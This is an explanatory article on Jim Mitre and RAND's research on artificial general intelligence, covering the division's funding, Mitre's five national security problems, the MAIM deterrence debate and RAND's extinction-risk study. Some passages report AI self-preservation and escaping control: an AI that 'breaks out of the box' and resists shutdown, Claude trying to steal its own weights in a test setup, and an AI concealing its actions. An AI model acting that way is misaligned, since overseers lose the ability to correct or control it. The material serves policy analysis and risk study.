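# Jim Mitre and RAND's research on artificial general intelligence and emerging risks

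## Mitre's posts at RAND and the division he built, to March 2026

Jim Mitre is an American defense strategist and, since January 2026, the chief research officer of RAND, a nonprofit research organization that works mostly for the US government. Before that he was the first head of RAND Global and Emerging Risks, the division that studies catastrophic risks and the security consequences of new technology. In 2025 he and his colleague Joel Predd published a paper on five national security problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would raise. Other researchers in the division have written about the race to build AGI and have run crisis games in which participants advise on an AI emergency.

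### RAND and its sponsors

RAND, founded in 1948, operates four federally funded research and development centers, independent bodies that each do research for part of the government. One works for the Air Force, one for the Army and one for the Department of Homeland Security, according to RAND's *About NSRD*. The fourth serves the Pentagon's civilian leadership, the Joint Staff, the Navy and the defense intelligence agencies, among others.

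RAND had revenue of $469.7 million, net of subcontracts, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *How We're Funded*. Federal agencies supplied about 71 percent of it. Contributions of $59.2 million and foundation money of $32.2 million together made up about a fifth. Private companies paid $2.9 million.

That fifth matters for the AGI work because a client who commissions a study chooses its subject. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told Schneider in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* that sponsors "own the question. We own the results." He also said that much of the money RAND could spend as it liked came from foundations. RAND started the AGI research on its own initiative and pays for it from operating income and gifts.

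RAND's audited *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that contributions rose from $32.7 million in fiscal 2024 to $96.7 million in fiscal 2025. RAND records an unconditional pledge in the year the donor makes it, so the increase probably overstates the change in what RAND had available to spend.

### What RAND means by AGI

In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd define AGI as human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks. They don't list the tasks or propose a test, and they call the threshold unknown and perhaps unknowable. They don't claim to know whether or when AGI will arrive. They argue for studying it because officials will have no ideas ready if the government assumes AGI is impossible and it arrives anyway. They add that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and militaries whether or not any company achieves AGI.

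OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with the Astra model it released on September 3, 2026. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser asked several researchers whether AGI had arrived and got incompatible answers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to the first large language models. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early chatbot was general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness disagrees, arguing that a truly intelligent system should not need the entire internet to learn. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, works faster with Astra but finds that it still lacks a creative spark.

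RAND still called AGI hypothetical in November 2026. Two people can accept Mitre and Predd's wording and still disagree about how many tasks make a "wide variety", so the wording can't settle the argument.

### Mitre's route to the division

Mitre has a law degree from the University of Virginia. At the start of his career he co-founded the SITE Institute, a private counterterrorism research organization, and he then spent more than a decade in the Department of Defense, mostly on strategy and force planning. His jobs there included executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which put long-term competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism in Pentagon planning. He also advised the deputy secretary of defense on data and AI. Between government posts he was chief strategy officer at Govini, a data analytics firm.

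At RAND, Mitre first directed the International Security and Defense Policy Program. The program is part of the National Security Research Division, whose clients include the Pentagon, the State Department and the defense organizations of US allies. He then moved to Global and Emerging Risks.

The exact dates of that move and of the division's founding are hard to establish. The speaker biography in SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk that Mitre gave to a Defense Department analysis program, describes him as the division's "inaugural vice president and director", so his tenure and the division began at about the same time. The division was running by autumn 2024, when RAND advertised for an associate director to work under its head. Some of its parts are older. Jeff Alstott testified to Congress as director of RAND's technology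 and security center in September 2023, according to a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), and RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative that December. The division itself probably started in 2023 or 2024.

### How the division changed between 2024 and 2026

RAND's 2024 job advertisement, *Associate Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division (GER)*, gives the clearest picture of the division as Mitre first ran it. RAND had such a division because, in its view, some risks exceed the responsibility of any one nation or department. The division had four research centers, on technology, biological threats, China and climate. It also housed RAND's international chairs, an advisory board of philanthropists, and seven "methods centers" for techniques such as gaming and causal inference.

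By 2026 the arrangement looked quite different.

| Subject | 2024 | 2026 | Director in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI and security | Technology and Security Policy Center | Center on AI, Security, and Technology | Sella Nevo |
| Biological threats | Meselson Center | Center on AI, Security, and Technology | Sella Nevo |
| AGI | Geopolitics of AGI Initiative | Center for the Geopolitics of AGI | Joel Predd |
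| China | China Research Center | China Research Center | Jude Blanchette |
| Climate | Center for Climate and Energy Futures | none listed | |
| US grand strategy | none listed | Center for Analysis of U.S. Grand Strategy | Miranda Priebe |
| Methods | seven centers | Pardee Center; Forecasting Initiative | Nidhi Kalra; Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo |

The Center on AI, Security, and Technology took over the work of two older centers. The merger makes sense because one of the main worries about AI is that it could help people make biological weapons. RAND says the center also studies the protection of advanced AI systems from theft and attack, AI's computing and energy needs, early detection of new pathogens, and "mirror life", a potential form of life built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger humans, animals and plants. The center is developing AI analysts to do its research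 at machine speed.

Predd's center has a narrower focus. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes three research questions: whether the capabilities people expect from AGI are feasible, what effects their use would have at home and abroad, and which policies governments and companies could adopt in response. The center also runs the crisis games.

The China Research Center covers subjects that RAND's military analysts tend not to study. RAND's *International Chairs* lists them as Chinese internal politics and decisionmaking; social, economic and environmental problems; and nonmilitary competition in diplomacy and science. Priebe's center studies the broad choices in American foreign and security policy. The Pardee Center works on long-range decisions under deep uncertainty, and the Forecasting Initiative works on predicting events that matter to policymakers. The division's mission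 statement still included climate after the climate center no longer appeared on the list of centers.

### The 2024 catastrophic risk assessment

RAND's broadest study of catastrophic risk in these years came from outside Mitre's division. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes the Act's definitions: an existential risk is the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, while a global catastrophic risk need only "significantly harm or set back human civilization". The two agencies turned to the research center that RAND operates for Homeland Security. According to a passage that Pielke reproduces, the team worked in the Disaster Management and Resilience Program of RAND's Homeland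 Security Research Division. The staff overlapped slightly with Mitre's division, since Nidhi Kalra, a co-author, heads the Pardee Center in Global and Emerging Risks.

The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each threat, Willis and colleagues summarized existing knowledge instead of running new experiments. They estimated likelihood and consequences where they could, then described what drives the risk, how uncertain the estimates are and whether they are likely to change in the next decade.

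RAND researchers concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been rising and would probably keep rising. According to *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, an October 2024 newsletter summary from RAND, the risk from supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets should hold steady or fall, while human activity appears to be increasing the other four risks, including AI. But the uncertainties about AI were so large that the researchers could not determine with any confidence how much its risk was changing. They said the overall level of risk depends partly on the pace of technological change and the maturity of global governance.

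### The donors

The division's website thanks 19 philanthropic supporters and gives no amounts. Good Ventures is a foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, a couple who also supply most of the money for Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The list also includes Chris Anderson and Jacqueline Novogratz, and the Audacious Project, a collaborative fund that backs large charitable projects. The others are the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Michael Tang, Longview, Founders Pledge, Effektiv Spenden, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Li Lu Humanitarian Foundation, the Valhalla, Sea Grape and Waking Up foundations, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Fathom and the division's own advisory board.

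Open Philanthropy's share is easier to trace because it published each gift separately. In October 2023 it gave $10.5 million to be spent at Matheny's discretion. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, he divided the money among a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a new China center and a fund for research on emerging technology. An earlier gift that April brought the 2023 total to about $16 million. Two gifts in 2024 added $7.5 million. Open Philanthropy also records a further $6 million that Matheny assigned to the Technology and Security Policy Center, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025. The total is roughly $32 million, though not all of it reached Mitre's division.

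The Audacious Project may have given the division almost as much. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports about $38 million for Canary, METR's joint project with RAND to look for dangerous capabilities in AI. About $17 million of that was for METR, and the remaining $21 million or so was presumably for RAND. According to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024), the goal is that by 2027 any new AI system could go through rigorous safety evaluations before its release.

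### The dispute over donors' influence

Reporters began examining the influence of this money in late 2023. In October Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, as Lazzaro (2023) recounted in Fortune. In December Politico reported that RAND staff had played a major part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. DFD's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an edition of Politico's technology newsletter, reported that some RAND employees feared their organization had become a vehicle for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose wealthy backers give great weight to the risk that AI could destroy humanity.

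A bipartisan group of House Science Committee members wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on December 14, 2023, to ask how its new AI Safety Institute would award research money (Nextgov, *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*, 2023). Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* connected the letter to a planned award to RAND. NIST answered that it was exploring a competitive process.

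Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, went further in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the committee published. He made RAND's AI work part of a broader accusation that the Biden administration was censoring speech. He wrote that the executive order contained all six of the recommendations that Alstott had given Congress the month before the order was issued. He also cited Matheny's role as a trustee of the AI company Anthropic, and asked RAND to name everyone who had advised the government on the order and everyone at RAND whose pay came from another organization.

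RAND rejected the suggestion of improper influence. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND exists to conduct research on critical topics and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). RAND said it had contributed initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions, whereas Politico had reported "substantial" written drafts. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. RAND says that donors and grantors have no influence over its findings or recommendations.

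The two sides are partly arguing about different things. RAND did help with the order, and the dispute is over how much. The match with Alstott's testimony is suggestive, but other people were recommending similar measures at the time. None of these critics produced a case in which a funder changed a RAND finding, but donors' influence over the choice of subject is much harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy made its grants under the heading of risks from advanced AI, and RAND says it needs philanthropy for questions its clients can't address. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which revived the issue over Matheny's time in the White House, concedes that donors often back people who already agree with them. That seems the most likely explanation in RAND's case too, and it still means wealthy people's concerns get more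 attention in Washington.

The criticism centered on Matheny and the technology center, not on Mitre. But Mitre's job included raising money. When RAND advertised for his successor, it listed revenue strategy and donor engagement among the director's duties, along with research priorities and hiring.

### The change of leadership in 2026

Mitre became senior vice president and chief research officer on January 12, 2026. He is responsible for all of RAND's US-based research, including setting its priorities and upholding standards of quality and independence (RAND, 2026). His responsibilities therefore now extend to fields such as health care and education, and he no longer runs the AGI work directly.

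Matan Chorev took over the division on March 12. He had been principal deputy director of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, and he joined RAND in March 2025 as Mitre's deputy, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026). RAND's *Matan Chorev* gives his title as Mitre's deputy as associate director, so it was probably the job RAND had advertised in autumn 2024. Chorev has since been responsible for the division's strategy, budget and staff. Predd is among the directors of its centers.

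## The five national security problems and their reception in Washington, from February 2025

Mitre and Predd published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* in February 2025. On March 25 Mitre presented its argument to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, speaking for himself and not for RAND. In his written testimony he asked senators to imagine that, within a few years, a leading AI lab announces a new model that can supply the equivalent of a million programmers on demand, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He then asked what the US government would do.

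In the hypothetical, which doesn't depend on any particular definition of AGI, the government learns of the change from a company's announcement. Mitre thought such a model could seriously disrupt the balance between offense and defense in cyberspace. Skilled programmers find and repair the flaws that attackers exploit, so the outcome would depend on who had the model and how quickly they used it.

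### Wonder weapons

A wonder weapon is a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example was a "splendid first cyber strike," in which an AI system finds and exploits flaws in an enemy's cyberdefenses so well that the enemy can't strike back in cyberspace. The phrase echoes nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys the other side's weapons before it can launch them. Deterrence works because an attacker expects retaliation, so a country that could prevent retaliation would have much less reason to hold back. Mitre warned that such an advantage could upset the military balance in important regions, create proliferation risks and speed up the race for AI.

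His example covers only cyber retaliation. A country whose networks were down could still retaliate with missiles, unless the attack had disabled those too. In June 2025, Mitre told SMA's audience that a wonder weapon might instead be a tool that accurately predicts the outcomes of complex scenarios, but said no such tools existed yet.

A splendid first cyber strike would also have to disable all of a country's cyber forces, which use many networks monitored by people. The attacker would need to be the only one with this capability, because defenders with similar models could find and fix the flaws first.

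### Systemic shifts in power

Mitre's argument about systemic shifts partly weakens his argument about wonder weapons. Drawing on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he told senators that the ability to adopt a new technology has tended to matter more than making a breakthrough first. A laboratory breakthrough does little for an army that can't afford to buy the resulting technology in bulk, or that won't retrain its officers and change how its units fight.

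He named three contests that AGI could tip: hiders against finders, precision against mass, and centralized against decentralized command. For instance, software that sifts sensor data very quickly could expose submarines that now rely on hiding, while cheap autonomous drones could make numbers matter more than accuracy. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing transcript, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), Mitre also said that companies making better use of AI were outcompeting those without it, and he expected the same among militaries.

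The problems of wonder weapons and a systemic shift overlap somewhat. In the June talk Mitre said that the first country to adopt AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which seems similar to what a wonder weapon would provide. But the two problems support quite different policies, since fear of wonder weapons is a reason to reach AGI first, while a country worried about a systemic shift has reason to spend money on training, networks and procurement.

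### Nonexperts and artificial entities

Mitre calls an AI that helps amateurs build dangerous weapons a "malicious mentor". It would explain the specific steps and put them in context, so more people could attempt them. He conceded that knowledge alone is not enough to build a weapon of mass destruction. Making a biological weapon, for example, also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. But he argued that advances in related fields are lowering these barriers, and that AI agents may carry out some of the tasks themselves.

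The gap between explaining a weapon and making one is narrowest for malware, Mitre's main example. Malware is only code, so an AI that can explain it may well be able to write it. That makes malware the easiest case for his argument, and evidence about it applies poorly to pathogens.

An AI might also become a danger in its own right. Mitre described a system with advanced programming skills that can "break out of the box" and operate across cyberspace beyond human control. It could be misaligned, acting in ways its designers or operators didn't intend. In the extreme case, called loss of control, it resists being turned off. It could do so without valuing its own survival, because it can't complete its objective once it's switched off.

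*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against sacrificing AI regulation for the sake of national security, cites Mitre and Predd on this kind of danger. It also quotes Anthropic's report that Claude sometimes tried to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, when it had an easy opportunity. Anthropic had built an artificial setup for the experiment. The result is evidence that a model can act against its developer, but it is less informative about whether a model could escape and keep operating.

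### Instability

Instability is the only one of the five problems that could arise without AGI existing. Mitre argued that countries' perceptions of whether AGI is feasible, and whether it would reward the first mover, could become as important as the technology. A government that wrongly believes its rival is months away from a wonder weapon may think waiting is dangerous, and so sabotage the rival's work or attack early. The rival, seeing the preparations, has its own reasons to act first. Mitre compared this to the miscalculations that people feared during the Cold War.

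Another paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), lists three threats: rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. Mitre and Predd discuss similar threats, but they treat inventing a weapon and adopting a technology as separate problems, and they also count the race to develop AGI as a problem.

### How solving one problem can worsen another

Mitre told SMA's audience that progress on one of the problems may undermine progress on others. His advice to the Senate is an example. In RAND's video of the testimony, he urged the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to let military operators experiment with AI. Doing this makes a government less likely to be caught by surprise, but it also gives a rival that hears about it more reason to fear a first strike.

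In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce risks from powerful technology, immediately objected, calling an AGI race "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024). The entries below apply Mitre and Predd's categories to the commission's proposal for illustration only, and assume a large, secretive government program.

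| Problem | How the program could help | How it could hurt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wonder weapons | The United States is likelier to have one first, and officials learn of it inside their own program | China speeds up its own search |
| Systemic shifts in power | Public money builds computing capacity that the military can use later | Secrecy delays adoption by ordinary units and companies |
| Nonexperts empowered to build weapons of mass destruction | Fewer people can use the most capable models | A thief who reaches the program gets a more dangerous model |
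| Artificial entities with agency | The government can require secure facilities and tests | Pressure to finish first leaves less time for testing |
| Instability | A very large lead might persuade rivals to give up | Rivals have a reason to sabotage the program before it succeeds |

Rivals would react when Congress approved the money, but the United States would gain a wonder weapon only if the program worked. Changing the plan to fix one problem would also worsen another. Slowing down for more tests would reduce the risk of losing control but make a Chinese lead more likely. Giving the whole military access would help with adoption but increase the chances of a leak.

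Mitre and Predd's list reveals such conflicts, but they do not weight the problems in a way that would settle them. Someone who thinks China is close behind and someone who thinks loss of control is likely could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about whether to fund the program.

### Whether AGI is too vague or remote to plan for

One objection to planning for AGI is that it has no agreed definition and no one can reliably predict when it will arrive, while the Pentagon has trouble with the AI it can already buy. A skeptic could cite another witness at the hearing, Dan Tadross of the AI company Scale AI, who said that the department hadn't launched a new AI program in nearly a decade. Tadross himself didn't use this as an argument against planning for AGI.

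Mitre and Predd see uncertainty as the reason to plan, because they consider being caught unprepared an unacceptable risk. Predd told The Trajectory, an interview podcast, that leaders should assume AGI will be transformational if it arrives. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) extends the argument to people who doubt AI's prospects, since events could force them to change their plans this decade anyway. At the hearing, Mitre agreed with the industry witnesses about existing AI. He thought the Pentagon's main failing was that it made no effort to anticipate where AI might be in a couple of years.

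I think this reply would satisfy few people who object to the vagueness.

A government can prepare for an event with no known date, as it does for earthquakes, but it has to recognize the event when it comes. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a discussion whose participants suggested addressing this problem by defining advanced AI in terms of capabilities that matter for security, such as automating much of research and development, working autonomously for long periods or shaping military outcomes. Their estimates of when AGI would arrive varied widely, though several noted that experts had moved their forecasts earlier. Mitre's example of a million programmers already fits this approach, because officials could test whether a model does the work without having to agree on whether to call it AGI.

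### The hearing and its audience

The Republican chairman, Mike Rounds, and the senior Democrat, Jacky Rosen, were the only senators at the public hearing, which lasted about an hour. It covered how the Pentagon could use AI in cyber operations. The two other witnesses came from companies that sell AI to governments.

In response to Mitre's warnings, Rounds said the United States couldn't slow down and asked how it could continue while keeping those dangers in mind. Mitre recommended understanding the technology, looking for military uses, and preparing plans for contingencies such as loss of control or a Chinese lead. Rosen asked how to develop guardrails and benchmarks without stifling innovation. Mitre favored tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a nonexpert design a bioweapon, and left the question of regulation to the government.

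Neither senator used the term AGI. They spent much of the hour on energy, procurement, hiring and human control of weapons. Rounds had clearly understood the warnings, but nothing in the questions suggests that either senator had begun using the five problems to think about policy.

Press coverage was similarly divided. The Washington Times (2025) opened its story with RAND's warning about wonder weapons. *Senate panel sees opportunity for accelerating use of artificial intelligence* (Weber, 2025) emphasized faster military adoption and what Tadross called an "implementation-first" approach.

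Mitre and his colleagues also briefed specialists. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center hosted Mitre, Predd, Alstott and their RAND colleague Casey Dugan on May 28, 2025, two weeks before the SMA talk to a defense audience. These invitations are good evidence of interest in the paper but not of much more, since no listener's decision can be traced to the talks.

Researchers have cited the paper for different purposes, which suggests it had a modest influence on the debate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites it alongside Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* for examples of weapons that could give one country a decisive advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites it to support a case for keeping regulation.

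### The 2026 National Defense Strategy

Mitre told senators that the five problems could serve as a rubric for judging how the next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI.

The public version, released on January 23, 2026, does badly on that test. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop (*New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’*, 2026) that AI appears once, in connection with factories. DefenseScoop counted more than 20 references to technology in the 2018 strategy, whose preparation Mitre had directed, and more than 70 in the 2022 one. The new strategy promises better cyberdefenses for the military and some civilian targets, which would help against a cyber wonder weapon, but it doesn't make that connection.

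The public document is only a summary of the classified strategy, as the British website KCSI points out, and the full version could discuss AGI at length. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9 gives some idea of the department's priorities. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote its instruction to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth was at least weighing two of the dangers on Mitre's list against each other, and he clearly gave priority to speed.

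### The AI Futures Steering Committee

AGI got more attention in Congress than in the Pentagon's public strategy. On July 31, 2025, four months after the hearing, Rounds introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Defense Department. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) would have had senior officials study the path toward AGI, rivals' progress, military uses and defenses against hostile use. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) lists the bill as a companion to the Senate's version of the annual defense authorization bill.

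A similar provision became section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization law on December 18, 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Congress changed the committee's name and, as Lawfare noted, left AGI undefined in the final text. Rounds's bill had defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead the committee. Its duties include assessing whether commanders can override AI systems, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

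Mitre's documented link to the bill is his testimony before Rounds, who asked him about the dangers of AI and later sponsored the bill. The substance also overlaps, since Mitre told Rounds that the Pentagon wasn't looking far enough ahead, and the committee's job is to look ahead. At the same hearing, Mitre raised the possible need for kill switches in military AI.

The only other evidence that Mitre's testimony influenced the bill is that it came first. Neither Rounds's bill nor DefenseScoop's account of the final provision mentions RAND. The bill's list of duties concentrates on rival countries and omits nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction and the danger that a race could start a war, both of which a drafter working from the five problems would probably have included. Rounds also had other sources for the idea, since the US-China commission had raised AGI with Congress in 2024.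 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, counts section 1535 among its policy wins. Mitre's testimony may well have encouraged Rounds, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it caused the bill.

Congress gave the steering committee no dedicated staff or budget. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline or that it had met. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth to have the committee examine China's AI security practices and the possible sabotage of frontier models, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). The committee's report to Congress is due January 31, 2027.

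## RAND reports on the AGI race and extinction risk, from spring 2025

Strategists had been arguing about the sabotage of AI projects for a year before Banks raised the subject with Hegseth. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, and three of Mitre's colleagues at RAND objected the same month. RAND researchers later published several reports about the race to AGI and one about whether AI could kill everyone. Mitre co-edited one volume and is not an author of the others, though most of the 2025 work appeared while he ran the division.

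### The dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country could use sole control of it to dominate every other country, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They concluded that rivals would sabotage the project before either happened, by quietly spoiling a training run or physically damaging data centers. If every government knew this, none would dare try for a monopoly. The proposal's name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoes the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

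Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) rejected the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr later restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The threat might not deter anyone either, because a government would lose its AI program whether it gave in or was attacked. Worst of all, each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the three feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

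In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Governments will spy on rival projects and prepare to attack them with or without MAIM, they argue, so governments would do better to discuss red lines, agree on steps of escalation and arrange inspections. They also think AI projects are easy to sabotage. The biggest data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, most labs have lax security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

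This partly answers the point about hundreds of targets, since an attacker might need to disable only the few sites training a rival's most advanced model. But the rival could move the work elsewhere or retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program, but China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons it could use to retaliate.

They suggest fully autonomous AI research as a red line, meaning research in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. But a lab could hand its research over to AI gradually, and a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell when the handover was complete. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with vague lines. American generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack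 with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

Their answer is weakest on what happens if a rival keeps racing despite the threat. They say the threat would still make the rival spend money on protection and reveal its intentions, after which other states could consider "sober next steps." They don't specify those steps, and war is an obvious possibility.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, were also unconvinced. In *Refining MAIM*, they drew on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence to list the conditions a threat must meet, including a clear red line and a credible commitment to impose consequences. They found that MAIM in its current form does not meet them.

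Mazarr bases his own alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, on a different forecast, that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. In that case no single breakthrough would let one country dominate the rest, and a first strike would gain little. He worries more about a growing number of separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to create a pathogen or a model causing harm on its own.

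Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it doesn't fall far behind. The most important part of his plan is resilience, which covers protecting infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and preparing the public for disruption. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence because it depends on both sides being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas nuclear peace depended on both being unable to.

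The two plans give nearly opposite advice about data centers. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend them, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening AI projects could look like a drastic escalation. If progress is gradual, Mazarr's advice seems clearly safer. But he admits that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and a rival's promise of restraint would do little to reassure a government that expected a sudden leap.

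### Whether AI could kill everyone

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead researcher, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, had proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. RAND's 2024 catastrophic risk assessment had included AI among six threats to civilization, but Vermeer's team considered only the risk that AI could cause the death of every human being.

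As Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team began with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They did not estimate a probability because they doubted that such forecasts help policymakers. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to.

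The team concluded that some people would survive a nuclear war, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. It judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team found that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but that deliberately mass-producing far stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

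Vermeer concluded that the original hypothesis did not fully hold, because extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. It would not happen by accident. An AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and conceal its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thought someone might plausibly build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. The Sociable, a technology news site, called the three cases simulations, but Vermeer describes something closer to a feasibility calculation.

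In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objected that an AI wouldn't have to start by killing everyone, because conquerors usually need to kill only enough people to end resistance. The Observatory's example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its count killed 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender. An AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory also pointed out that RAND gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods.

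This is a good objection to how Vermeer's team measured difficulty. An AI that already governed people could meet two of the four requirements, physical control and human help, much more easily. But the Observatory says little about how an AI would gain that power, and it concedes that its scenario is speculative.

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development. He says a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits. This overlooks a pause, which could delay the benefits without giving them up. He supports AI safety research, along with fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. These would reduce the danger whether or not AI was the cause.

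As of September 2026, experts still generally agreed that existing chatbots were not plotting to end the world, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios also reported recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own and noted that a RAND report that April had listed nine strategies for mitigating the risk.

### Eight futures after AGI

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (July 2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues considered who would benefit from AGI. They did the work in Mitre's division and thanked its management team. They assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world, then sorted its possible consequences by whether one actor or many developed it.

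They reviewed existing research, drafted scenarios, and tested the drafts in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They then revised the scenarios and settled on eight.

| Outcome | Many developers | One dominant developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
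| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In "The New '90s", the United States leads a centralized effort and other countries trail. The title refers to the decade after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no equal. In "Cold War 2", there are several developers, and America's rivals, especially China, benefit as the technology spreads. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter summary, also describes "The Corked Bottle", in which the world decides to stop developing AGI because of a large-scale AI malfunction.

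A reader who finds "The New '90s" plausible has a reason to support concentrating talent and computing power in one American project. That project would look much less attractive to someone who expected "Authoritarian Advantage", where China concentrates the same resources, or "The AGI Coup", where concentrating them leaves both governments weaker.

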